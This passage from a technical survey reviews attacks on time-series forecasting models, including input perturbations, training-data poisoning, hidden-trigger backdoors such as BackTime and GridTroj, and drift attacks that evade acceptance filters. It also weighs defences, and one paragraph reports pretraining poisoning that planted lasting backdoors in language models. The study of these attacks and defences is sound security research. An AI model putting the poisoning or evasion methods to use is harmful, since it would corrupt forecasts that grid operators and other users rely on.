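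Attacks also do less harm when the attacker doesn't know the outcome. Suppose that the forecast on the true history is 3 too high, and the attacker can shift it by 2 in either direction. An attacker who knows the outcome pushes the forecast up and raises the squared error from 9 to 25. An attacker who has to guess the direction raises it to 25 half the time and lowers it to 1 the other half, for an average of 13, so the average increase is 4 instead of 16. Experiments that give the attacker the true future can therefore overstate the harm considerably, particularly when the forecasts were already inaccurate.

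### Targets and distributions

An attacker can make a forecast wrong by any amount and in many ways, rather than just switching the answer from one category to another as with a classifier. If the correct forecasts are 10, 12 and 14, an attacker might aim for 13, 15 and 17 (a shift), 15, 18 and 21 (a change of scale) or 10, 8 and 6 (a reversed trend). Some models cannot produce certain targets. For example, a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 always forecasts a return towards the average, so no false reading can make it predict a growing departure.

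*Fre-CW* (2025) presents a targeted attack that compares the forecast with the target both value by value and by frequency. The frequency comparison uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a series as a sum of cycles, so the attack can aim directly at features such as the strength of a daily cycle. In the paper's experiments, this reportedly made attacks more effective and less noticeable. The method needs regularly spaced readings, because the Fourier transform assumes them.

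When a forecast is probabilistic, an attacker can also choose which of its statistics to change. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attack neural networks that predict a distribution for the next value, draw a random value from it, and feed that value back in to predict the next distribution. Repeating this many times gives a set of possible futures. The attacker picks a statistic of these futures, such as their average on day ten or the chance that a share price passes some level, and moves its expected value towards a target.

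In these networks, both the centre and the width of each distribution depend on the history. An attacker could therefore try to make the forecast overconfident while barely moving its centre. This is impossible with the first-order autoregression, whose interval has the same width after any reading.

The difficulty is to find the gradient of an average over random futures, which has no formula in these models. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare two estimates. The score-function method draws futures and gives each one a weight based on how a change in the readings would alter its probability. The reparametrisation method writes each random value as

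y = centre + width · η

where η is standard normal noise. It holds the noise fixed and calculates how the same future would move if the readings changed.

Reparametrisation can give much more precise gradient estimates than the score-function method. Suppose the forecast is normal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker wants to estimate how much the average outcome changes per unit rise in that mean. The right answer is 1. Reparametrisation gives exactly 1 from every sample, whereas the score-function estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 1. In tests on stock trading and electricity consumption, Dang-Nhu and colleagues found that reparametrisation also produced the better attacks.

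Their method also covers forecasts that depend on an assumption about the future, such as the distribution of the next nine values if the tenth is at least 3. Such forecasts are useful for pricing options whose payoff depends on whether a share price reaches a certain level.

### Misleading one series through others

Many forecasters predict several related series together. Suppose a model forecasts demand in one district as 0.5 times that district's last reading plus 0.3 times a neighbouring district's last reading. Raising the neighbour's reading by 5 raises the forecast by 1.5, even though every reading from the first district is correct.

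In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) tested indirect attacks on DeepVAR, a neural network that gives probabilistic forecasts for many series at once. They used ten series from each of four collections: individual customers' electricity use, San Francisco car lane occupancy, New York taxi rides and Wikipedia page views. On the electricity data, the network read 96 hours and forecast the next 24. The attacker tried to distort the forecast of one customer's use in the final hour without altering any of that customer's readings.

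The budget limited how many of the other series the attacker could alter, and limited each change to half the largest value in the history. The target was either half or double the model's own forecast, and Liu and colleagues reported whichever gave the larger error. They used two attacks. One picked a fixed set of series to alter, while the other picked the set at random from a distribution fitted to do the most harm. The table gives the average quantile loss, scaled by the size of the outcomes:

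| Limit on altered series | Electricity, fixed set | Electricity, random set | Traffic, fixed set | Taxi, fixed set | Wikipedia, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 1.21 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 1.32 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 | 1.64 | 0.277 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 2.03 | 0.426 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 | 0.362 | 2.37 | 0.517 |

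On the electricity data, altering one other series raised the loss by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%. But the results vary a lot, with a reported spread of 0.17 without an attack and 0.21 with one altered series, so the 20% increase is weak evidence on its own. On the traffic data, where the attacker targeted two series and the last two hours, the attack with a fixed set of series did no harm until it could alter five. Indirect attacks clearly work when the attacker controls many of the inputs, but the evidence for attacks through only one or two series is less convincing.

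Some features of the design favour the attacker. A change of up to half the largest past value would often be easy to see on a chart, although Liu and colleagues describe the attacks as imperceptible. Reporting the larger of two errors gives the attacker some hindsight, because nobody knows during the attack which direction will do more damage. The random attack keeps to its limit on the number of series only on average and can exceed it in individual cases, so the two attacks are not held to quite the same limit.

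Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could design the changes without knowing how the series are related. They altered one series to mislead a model of that series alone, then fed the result to DeepVAR. The loss for the target series rose from 0.288 to 0.322. When they designed the changes for DeepVAR itself, the loss rose to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

### One reading, many windows

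Unlike separate photographs, the history windows of successive forecasts overlap. If a model uses the last 96 hourly readings and issues a forecast every hour, each reading appears in 96 windows. Most published attacks calculate a new perturbation for each window, so they may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. An attacker who tampers with a sensor cannot do this, because the sensor reports one value for each hour.

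If a forecaster continues the line through the last two readings, an attacker who can change each reading by at most e can raise today's forecast by at most 3e. To do so, the attacker has to raise the latest reading by e and lower the one before it by e. Tomorrow, the reading the attacker raised will be the earlier of the two, and the attacker would need to have lowered it to raise tomorrow's forecast by 3e.

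An attacker who wants every forecast to be too high can therefore raise them by only e on average. For linear forecasters in general, consistency reduces the largest average shift in one direction from e · Σ |w(i)| to e · |Σ w(i)|, because each reading eventually passes through every position in the window. An attacker who doesn't care about direction may still achieve the full shift of e · Σ |w(i)|. For example, alternately raising and lowering successive readings by e shifts every line forecast by 3e, alternately up and down.

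Su and colleagues require the change to a reading to be the same in every window that contains it, and call this a temporally unified adversarial perturbation. Their method adds up the gradients from all those windows, updates the change, and repeats this ten times. They tested it on four neural networks and three datasets, with windows and horizons of 96 steps and changes of at most 10% of each reading. The attacker had full access to the model.

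On average over the four networks, the mean squared error rose by 10.9% for electrical transformer data, 25.7% for electricity use and 9.5% for traffic. The best of the older methods raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%, after Su and colleagues made those methods consistent by randomly keeping one of the conflicting changes for each reading. This repair is crude and probably understates how well the older methods could do.

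On traffic data with the TimesNet network, older gradient attacks raised the error by 60% to 105% when they could change the same reading differently in each window. The consistent attack, which must change a reading the same way in every window, raised it by 15.5%. Much of the vulnerability in earlier experiments may thus depend on an ability that few real attackers have. This is only one network and one dataset, though, and some of the numbers look odd. The one-step method and the basic iterative method both raised the error by exactly 85.88%, as would be expected if the gradient's signs never changed over ten steps, which would be surprising for a neural network.

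Su and colleagues also tried perturbations designed for one network on the other three. The average increase in error was 6.5% for transformer data, 8.0% for electricity and 2.1% for traffic. The perturbations sometimes improved the forecasts. Those designed for TimesNet, for example, lowered another network's error on traffic data by 2.7%.

### Readings the forecaster has already used

In a live system, timing also limits the attacker. Changing a reading after the forecaster has used it cannot affect forecasts already issued. It can affect later forecasts only if the forecaster rereads the value from a record the attacker can edit, and anyone who kept a copy of the original could spot the change.

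How much this slows the attacker depends on the forecaster. Suppose an attacker can add e to each new reading, starting today. In a first-order autoregression, the first altered reading has its full effect on the forecast immediately. A forecast that averages the last 100 readings shifts by e/100 after one altered reading, e/10 after ten, and e after 100.

The method of Su and colleagues meets the consistency requirement, but it uses future data that a real attacker would not have. It chooses the change to each reading using every window that contains the reading, along with the true outcomes that follow each window. With windows and horizons of 96 steps, this includes values up to 191 steps after the reading. Its results therefore probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve.

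*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who acts as data arrive and stores only a limited stretch of recent readings. The forecaster is a neural network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead, with a prediction interval. The attacker knows the network and attacks fewer than 10% of steps, choosing those whose intervals are among the widest in recent history. The paper reports that the attack makes errors up to 2.17 times as large on one dataset and 2.42 times as large on another.

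These ratios compare the method with an attack that ignores the intervals, not with forecasts on correct data. The errors also cover only the attacked steps, and there are no figures for forecast accuracy on those steps without an attack. This is a serious gap, because the method selects steps that are hard to predict. *INTARG* describes a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but a wide interval normally means the model is uncertain.

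The results suggest that much of the error at the selected steps existed before the attack. In the second dataset, tripling the size of the changes in the one-step attack from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error at those steps only from 0.230 to 0.257. For the attack that ignored the intervals, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends back to a change of zero gives errors of roughly 0.22 and 0.07. This crude calculation implies that the selected steps would have had about three times the error of the others even without an attack.

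It is also unclear whether the attack accounts for the overlap between windows. *INTARG* describes the inputs at unselected steps as clean, but a false reading would normally stay in the window for several more steps.

### When is a large response an error?

A small change in a forecaster's input history can be a good reason to change the forecast, because the change may be real. This differs from image classification, where a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake.

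An attack can therefore succeed even if the forecaster has no flaw. Suppose that, for the series with coefficient 0.8, a badly fitted model gives the last reading its correct weight but also gives weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to two older readings that contain no useful information. An attacker can shift its forecast by 1.4e, of which 0.8e would also occur with an accurate forecaster and 0.6e comes from the bad fit. Liu and colleagues and Su and colleagues used real data in their experiments. Nobody knows the best possible forecaster for such data, so the errors they report combine the two parts.

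Accurate data can also mislead a forecaster. Liu and colleagues motivate indirect attacks with the example of an investor who buys other companies' shares to distort the forecast for a target share. The resulting prices are real and correctly recorded. Suppose two shares usually move together because the same news affects both, and the model has learned this pattern. Buying one share moves its price without any news, so the pattern fails and the forecast for the other share is wrong.

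Researchers have defined illegitimate changes in several ways. The most common definition limits the size of the change, which is easy to apply but depends on the units. A limit of 10% of each reading allows a change of 2 degrees at 20 °C but 29 degrees if the same temperature is written as 293 kelvin. Su and colleagues also require the forecast to be acceptably close to the outcome before the change and unacceptably far from it afterwards. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the outcome, which makes sense when an attacker falsifies a reading but not when the attacker alters the process being forecast.

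A size limit also does not account for how the changes are arranged. The table shows four ways of changing the last 100 readings of the series with coefficient 0.8, whose disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. No change is larger than 1. The last column gives the expected increase in the sum of squared disturbances calculated from the altered record. For correct data, that sum is about 100 and typically varies by about 14.

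| Change | Shift in average of 100 readings | Shift in 0.8 × last reading | Shift in line through last two | Increase in squared disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raised by 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Alternately lowered and raised by 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 322 |
| Random signs | about 0.1 | 0.8 | about 2.2 | 163 |
| Only the last raised by 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |

A definition based on plausibility would exclude the alternating pattern, because the series would almost never produce it, but would allow the attacker to raise every reading by 1. Plausibility is hard to measure when nobody knows the process that generates the series. One attack that Su and colleagues review uses cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of the original and altered series. Doubling every reading leaves this measure at its maximum, so it cannot be the only limit on the attacker's changes.

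Errors are also harder to blame on the forecaster when the altered history is plausible. If that history looks exactly like one that could have occurred, a good forecaster should treat it as real. In the last row of the table, the false reading looks like an ordinary disturbance, and a forecaster that ignored every change of this size would miss most of the real movement in the series.

Another approach is to judge the forecaster by its stability, or how far the forecast can move for a given change in the readings. This doesn't require deciding which histories are plausible, but a forecaster that always predicts the same value is perfectly stable and usually useless. Even moderate stability can make forecasts less accurate. Lowering the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the effect of a false reading of +5 from 4 to 2.5, but raises the average squared error on correct data by 25%.

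One could instead compare the forecaster's response to a change with how the series behaved after similar past changes. If the next value has usually risen by 0.8 after an unexpected rise of 1, a forecast that rises by 1.4 has risen too much. This works only if similar changes have happened often enough to measure what usually follows them. Su and colleagues observe that older gradient attacks often add rapid, irregular noise to a series, and past data may contain nothing similar.

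## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

The attacks in the last section change what a forecaster reads and leave its parameters alone. Poisoning changes the parameters by altering the training records. This is a problem on two levels. The developer fits a model to whatever the archive contains, and the attacker, who expects this, chooses changes d to the true records X:

choose d within the budget to maximise damage(θ(d)),

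where θ(d) = the parameters with the lowest training loss on X + d

The damage appears in later forecasts. Finding the best changes d to the training data takes a lot of computation for neural networks, because each candidate requires fitting the model again. Attackers therefore usually work with a stand-in model and alternate between improving the model and improving the changes.

The autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 and disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 produces a series with a standard deviation of 1.67. Suppose every reading in a long training record of this series is off by 0.5, less than a third of that standard deviation. If the signs of the errors are random, the fitted coefficient drops to 0.73 and the average squared error of later one-step forecasts rises by about 1%. An attacker who chooses the signs to weaken the link between neighbouring readings can lower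 the coefficient to about 0.53, which raises the average squared error by about 20%.

### Degradation, steering and backdoors

*Data Poisoning* (2024), a paper on power grids, describes an attack meant to make forecasts of electricity demand worse in general. The attack used false training records of demand, temperature or both, and it worked even with detectors in place.

Other attackers want forecast errors that serve a purpose. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that poisoned a linear forecaster to raise a grid's operating costs. The attack altered half of the training samples, which few attackers could do unnoticed.

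A backdoor is harder to discover. The attacker inserts a short pattern, the trigger, at several points in the training data, each time followed by a chosen target pattern. The fitted model forecasts normally until the trigger appears in its history window, and then it forecasts the target pattern. Tests on correct data will not reveal the problem. However, the attacker needs access to the training records and later to the live readings.

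### One altered reading, many training windows

Training windows overlap, and each contains both the history and the values to be predicted. With 12 steps of history and a horizon of 12, every reading appears in 24 windows, 12 times as an input and 12 times as a target. With 96 steps of history and a horizon of 720, it appears in 816 windows.

A trigger of four readings followed by a target pattern of seven therefore overlaps 34 of the shorter windows. Only one of them has the complete trigger in its history and the complete pattern in its future. The others contain fragments, so no sharp line separates poisoned from clean samples. If the attacker repeats the insertion every 33 steps, every window contains at least one false reading, and a developer who discarded all affected windows would have no training data left.

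### BackTime

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series. The attacker can make changes of limited size to chosen series in the training data and does not need to know which model the developer will train. Once the model is in use, the attacker has to construct each trigger from past readings alone, because the trigger must be in place before the model makes its forecast.

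They tested three neural networks on five datasets, with the window, trigger and pattern lengths given above. The attacker inserted triggers at 3% of time steps in 30% of the series. Each insertion overwrites 11 readings, so if the insertions do not overlap, they replace a third of the readings in the affected series and a tenth of the whole dataset.

The table gives mean absolute errors averaged over the three networks. The last three columns show the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a lower figure means the attacker has more control. For clean training, this distance is measured on inputs without a trigger.

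| Data | Ordinary error, clean training | Ordinary error, BackTime | Distance from pattern, clean training | Distance, random trigger | Distance, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.3 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.3 | 22.6 | 46.8 | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.3 | 19.7 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 21.5 |
| Weather | 12.8 | 8.4 | 94.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| Transformer (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

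On the first traffic dataset, the triggered forecasts were about as close to the attacker's pattern as ordinary forecasts were to the actual values. On four of the five datasets, a random trigger achieved at least three quarters of BackTime's reduction in the distance between forecast and pattern. Repeatedly pairing a trigger with a pattern thus accounts for more of the danger than the trigger's design does. Design mattered more for some networks. With TimesNet on the first traffic dataset, the random trigger had no effect, while BackTime reduced the distance from 28.6 to 20.8.

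The weather figures may not be reliable. Poisoning can hardly explain why the ordinary error fell by a third, so the results probably vary a lot between training runs.

Lin and colleagues also tried to find the altered segments with two anomaly detectors. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Two detectors are a small sample, but both had the advantage of being trained on clean data from the same source.

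### Longer forecasts and costlier errors

BackTime's target pattern begins right after the trigger and covers a few steps. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) lets the pattern begin later in the forecast.

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack from 12 steps to 720. It reports that the attack still works when only 1% of the training samples contain poison, and that it changes the ordinary error by less than 1% on average. The attacker is stronger than BackTime's because it controls the outside service that the victim uses for training, and so can change the training process as well as the data. Of the defences tested, only further training on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost completely, but a developer with that much verified data could train on it from the start.

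Chen and colleagues point out that the harm from a forecast error depends on conditions in the grid as well as the size of the error. A grid operator with idle power stations at four in the morning can absorb a 10% error that would force expensive purchases at the evening peak. Their attack, GridTroj, searches for the part of the forecast where an error would most disrupt the grid's operation, and it builds the target pattern from real past episodes, which makes the pattern plausible. They report that GridTroj caused more disruption than earlier attacks on three grid-management tasks. A low average error under attack is therefore only weak evidence that the grid is safe.

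Other researchers work on defence. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants receive poisoned models and have to reconstruct the triggers. The models respond to a trigger by forecasting a copy of it. The organisers warn that such a false forecast could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode.

### Why robust losses and filters miss a trigger

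Robust losses limit the influence of large false targets. Huber's loss would hardly help against the attacker who lowered the coefficient to 0.53. That attacker never moved a reading by more than 0.5, so few errors become large enough for the loss to clip.

Robust losses fail against a backdoor for a different reason. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 training windows contain a trigger followed by a false value of 15, and that values near 10 follow the other 970. A forecaster that predicts a constant and minimises absolute error will choose the median, which the 30 false values barely change from about 10. A neural network that can recognise the trigger fits the two groups separately, and every target in the smaller group is false, so the median there is 15. Lin and colleagues trained their stand-in model with a form of Huber's loss, and the backdoor still worked.

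In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from research on classifiers and found that most did little. On the first traffic dataset, without a defence, forecasts triggered by BackTime were at a distance of 14.2 from the attacker's pattern, where a larger distance is better. Three methods that filter out suspicious samples left the distance between 14.0 and 15.2, because they score each window as a whole and the 70% of series that the attacker left alone dominate the score. Two methods that flag samples with unusual training losses reached 14.5 and 15.9, because the losses of poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few passes through the data. Further training on verified data did somewhat better, at 18.2 to 19.7. The best of the older methods, in which the defender plants their own backdoor, reached 22.4 but also needs verified data.

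Their own method, TimeGuard, judges each series separately and needs no verified data. It uses two signs of poisoning:

- A backdoor works best when the poisoned windows closely resemble one another, so the method distrusts windows with many near-copies.
- A trigger helps to predict the target pattern, but the pattern need not help to predict the trigger. The method therefore trains a second model to run backwards in time and distrusts windows where it does badly.

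Training starts with the windows that pass both tests and gradually adds more. The distance rose to 39.3, while the ordinary error rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. The increase in distance depended on judging each series separately, and without that step the distance was 14.9. When Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker adapt to both tests, the distance fell to 30.6, still about twice the distance for the same attack without a defence.

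The paper's summary puts the loss of ordinary accuracy within 5%, but it was 14% on the transformer data under BackTime, and the method barely beat the best older one. A forecast also scores well on the paper's measure whenever it misses the attacker's pattern, even if it misses the truth too. The distance rose to 104.7 with a random trigger, but that alone does not show that the forecasts became accurate.

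### Poisoning through refitting

Many developers refit their models as data arrive, so poisoning can continue after deployment. *Curie* (2016) distinguishes models that update with each new observation from models that retrain periodically on stored data, and notes that the stored data are collected in a hostile environment. Models that update with each observation have the same weakness, and they leave less time to check the data.

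A common precaution is to learn only from readings that look normal. Suppose a forecaster predicts the average of the last ten accepted readings and rejects any reading more than 3 away from its forecast. When the forecast is at the true level of 0, it rejects a sudden false reading of 10. But if an attacker always reports 2 above the current forecast, the filter accepts every reading. After 21 such readings, the forecast has climbed to 7.1, so the filter accepts a reading of 10.

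*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) demonstrates this against detectors that predict sensor values and raise an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the predictions. Only readings that cause no alarm enter the next round of training, so the attacker has to change them gradually. Eventually the detector accepts a false water level that it would have flagged at first. An attacker who does not know the retraining schedule has to keep inserting false readings until they take effect.

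Monitoring a model's accuracy may not give enough warning of poisoning. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attacker who prepares a model over many updates while its accuracy stays in the usual range, then ruins it with a single batch of data. Alarms that detect changes in the data are also unreliable. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports a test of network-traffic classifiers with a poisoning rate of 40%, in which only one of 24 such alarms coincided with a poisoned sample.

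Developers can instead limit what an update may change. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that recent methods for pretrained forecasting models tend to adjust small added components and keep the main model fixed. This reduces the harm from anomalous readings but also slows adaptation to real change. Developers can also compare each refitted model with an old one. In the example above, the comparison would reveal the climb from 0 to 7.1, though a real rise would look the same.

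### Cleaning readings before they enter the archive

Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) tested a more active filter on wireless traffic in *Breaking Boundaries*. Their main forecaster learns from clean data and the attacker alters its inputs at test time, so the attack belongs with the perturbations of the last section, although they call it poisoning. The study is relevant here because they also suggest using the filter to keep false readings out of the training data.

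They forecast hourly call volumes at 100 base stations in Milan, with seven weeks of data for training and one for testing. The forecaster was an LSTM that read three past values, from one, two and 24 hours earlier. A white-box attacker could change any of the three by up to a set share of the range of traffic volumes. The defence first classifies each sequence as normal or altered, then passes the suspicious ones through a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the original values. The table compares its mean squared error with that of an undefended forecaster and one trained only on altered sequences, for changes of up to 30% of the range:

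| Altered sequences | Altered readings in each | Undefended | Trained on altered data | Classifier and denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.0212 | 0.0513 | 0.0251 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.0662 | 0.0544 | 0.0507 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 |

The filter reduces accuracy only slightly on clean data and helps when the attack is widespread, but the undefended forecaster did better under a light attack. The comparison also overstates the filter's benefit. The traffic volumes have an average standard deviation of 0.26, so always forecasting the mean would give an error of about 0.07. The forecaster trained on altered data had an error of 0.0509, which is not much better, probably because its training data included no clean sequences. The attacker also targeted the undefended forecaster and did not try to deceive the classifier or the denoiser.

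A more basic problem with using the filter to protect the archive is that its classifier recognised only 61% of clean sequences as clean, so it would send almost two in five good records through the denoiser. Ilbert and colleagues attribute this to the large natural swings in the data. An attack that stays within those swings is hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

### Poison in pretraining data

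A developer who downloads a pretrained forecasting model also inherits the effects of any corrupted data it was trained on. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned text making up 0.1% of language models' training text planted backdoors that survived several later stages of training on clean data. The attack grew more effective as the models got larger.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a forecasting corpus, so it is unclear whether a trigger in a few of its many series would survive in the same way. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) notes that the developers of these models draw on data that was already public, which gives an attacker an opportunity to plant one. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that the papers introducing the models it tested do not document every corpus in full, so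 buyers and users can't easily check the data themselves.

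## Defences for forecasting models and what they guarantee

To protect forecasts from false readings in the history window, a developer can train the forecaster on altered inputs, average its forecasts over noisy copies of the history, or try to detect and repair altered readings before the forecaster uses them.

### Adversarial training of a linear forecaster

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training window with the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

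choose θ to minimise the average over windows of [ max over d within the budget of loss(f(x + d; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the list of parameters, x is a history window, d is the attacker's change and y is the true outcome. The inner step attacks the current model, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that attack.

For a linear forecaster with weights w(i), the inner step has the exact solution derived earlier: changes of at most e per reading can move the forecast by up to e · Σ |w(i)| in either direction. The attacker picks the direction that leads away from the outcome, so

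worst absolute error = |y − w·x| + e · Σ |w(i)|

The second term is the same for every window, so adversarial training minimises the average absolute error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Statisticians call this penalised regression. The lasso, a common method for dropping weak predictors, combines the same penalty with squared error. If the budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to r, the penalty becomes r · √(Σ w(i)²).

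For the autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.8, disturbances with a standard deviation of 1, and e equal to 0.5, the ordinary forecast has an average absolute error of 0.80 on correct data and 1.20 under the worst attack. The penalised fit lowers the coefficient to 0.56, which raises the error on correct data by 8%, to 0.86, and lowers the error under the worst attack by 5%, to 1.14. If e is above about 1.06, the best coefficient is zero and the forecaster ignores the last reading.

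These figures assume an attacker who knows the outcome and always moves the forecast away from it. If the attacker has to choose the direction at random, the average error is 0.86 with the ordinary coefficient and 0.89 with the penalised one, so the defence makes the forecast slightly worse.

Forecasters that predict many steps at once can also amplify changes to the history. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, consider a linear forecaster that multiplies the history by a matrix H. If the changes have a Euclidean size of at most 1, the forecasts together move by at most the largest singular value of H, which is the greatest factor by which H can stretch a vector. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient a and horizon h, this factor is √(a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2h)). With a coefficient of 0.8, it is about 1.3 for both 24 and 96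 steps, but with a coefficient of 1.05, it is about 10 for 24 steps and 355 for 96. A developer can therefore remove one source of risk by checking that the fitted model is stable.

### Approximate attacks on neural networks

No formula gives the worst change to a neural network's inputs, so the developer runs a gradient attack for a few steps at each training update and trains on the altered inputs it produces. With ten attack steps, each update needs about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

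The attack used in training may also miss the worst change. In the earlier example, a change of d moved the forecast by d − d². A one-step attack with a budget of 1 tries only d = 1, where the forecast does not move, so training against it would leave the forecaster open to a change of 0.5, which moves the forecast by 0.25. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* that adversarial training has been the most successful defence in experiments but lacks a proved guarantee.

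Liu and colleagues, whose indirect attacks altered other series to mislead the forecast of a target series, also tested a min-max defence. They trained a second network to produce harmful changes, alternating between updates to it and to the forecaster. They compared this defence with two others: adding random noise to the training data, and combining that noise training with randomised smoothing, described below. The table gives the average quantile loss without an attack and when the attacker could alter every series except the targets. Each network forecast ten series, including two targets for the traffic data and one for each of the other datasets.

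| Data | Attack | No defence | Noise in training | Noise and smoothing | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | None | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| | All non-targets | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | None | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| | All non-targets | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Taxi | None | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| | All non-targets | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
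| Wikipedia | None | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| | All non-targets | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Min-max training had the lowest loss under attack on all four datasets, by a wide margin on traffic and Wikipedia data. On electricity data, it reduced quantile loss under attack from 0.828 to 0.750 but raised the average percentage error from 101% to 125%. When the attacker used a random set of electricity series, limited to one on average, all three defences had a higher quantile loss (0.49 to 0.59) than the undefended network (0.44). The results also vary a lot. On Wikipedia data, the min-max model did slightly better under attack than without one, probably by chance rather than because of the defence.

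### Randomised smoothing

Yoon and colleagues call a probabilistic forecaster ε–η robust at a given history if every change to that history smaller than η moves the forecast for each future step by less than ε. They measure the movement by the type-1 Wasserstein distance, which for a single quantity is the average gap between the quantiles of the two forecasts. For a normal forecast, the distance is 4 if the centre shifts by 4 and the width stays the same, and about 0.8 if the centre stays the same and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The definition therefore covers attacks on the stated uncertainty as well as on the central forecast.

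Randomised smoothing changes how a developer uses a forecaster, without retraining it:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in the history window.
2. Run the forecaster on the noisy copy and draw one possible future from its forecast.
3. Repeat this many times, and use the collection of futures as the forecast.

Let G(r) be the probability that the smoothed forecast gives to outcomes of at most r. Yoon and colleagues prove that, for very small changes to the history,

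movement per unit of change ≤ (1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and the size of a change is its Euclidean size.

The proof treats one level r at a time. G(r) is an average, over the noise, of probabilities between 0 and 1. Changing the history moves the centre of the noise, which changes the weights in this average. The average changes fastest, at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r)))/σ, when the original forecaster gives a probability of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Integrating this maximum rate over all levels gives the bound, because the type-1 Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distributions.

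If the smoothed forecast is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then Φ⁻¹(G(r)) is (r − m)/s. The integral of φ((r − m)/s) over r is s, so the forecast moves by at most s/σ per unit of change in the input.

In the autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.8, only the last reading matters, and noise in that reading raises the variance of the forecast from 1 to 1 + 0.64σ². The table compares the resulting bound with the true movement:

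| Noise σ | Standard deviation of smoothed forecast | Bound s/σ | True movement per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.82 | 0.8 |

Smoothing does not protect this forecaster, because the added noise averages out and a false reading still moves the forecast by 0.8 per unit. More noise tightens the bound without reducing this effect, and it makes the forecast much wider.

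Smoothing helps when a forecaster reacts abruptly. Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 if the last reading is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Near a reading of 0, a tiny change can move the forecast by 10. After smoothing with σ = 1, a change of 0.1 moves the average forecast by only about 0.4, but the forecast gives 0 and 10 a probability of about one half each, so it no longer favours either value.

### What the certificate covers

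The bound is local, so it applies only to very small changes around one history. If the last reading in this example is −3, the bound is 0.044 per unit. Applying that rate to a change of 3 would give a movement of 0.13, but raising the reading from −3 to 0 moves the average forecast by 5.

Yoon and colleagues also prove a finite bound for changes of any size, provided the mean and variance of the forecasts are limited. When all forecasts lie in a range of width R, their argument shows that the forecast moves by at most 0.4 · R/σ per unit of change, because φ is never above 0.4. For the forecaster that predicts 0 or 10, this limit is 4 per unit of change, which allows for the movement of 5.

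Yoon and colleagues take a sharper result for a single probability from earlier work on smoothing. If the smoothed forecast gives an event a probability p, a change of size c can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + c/σ). Suppose a grid operator's smoothed forecast gives a 5% chance that demand will exceed capacity. If an attacker can make changes with a total size of σ/2, the forecast on the true history could have been anything from 1.6% to 12.6%.

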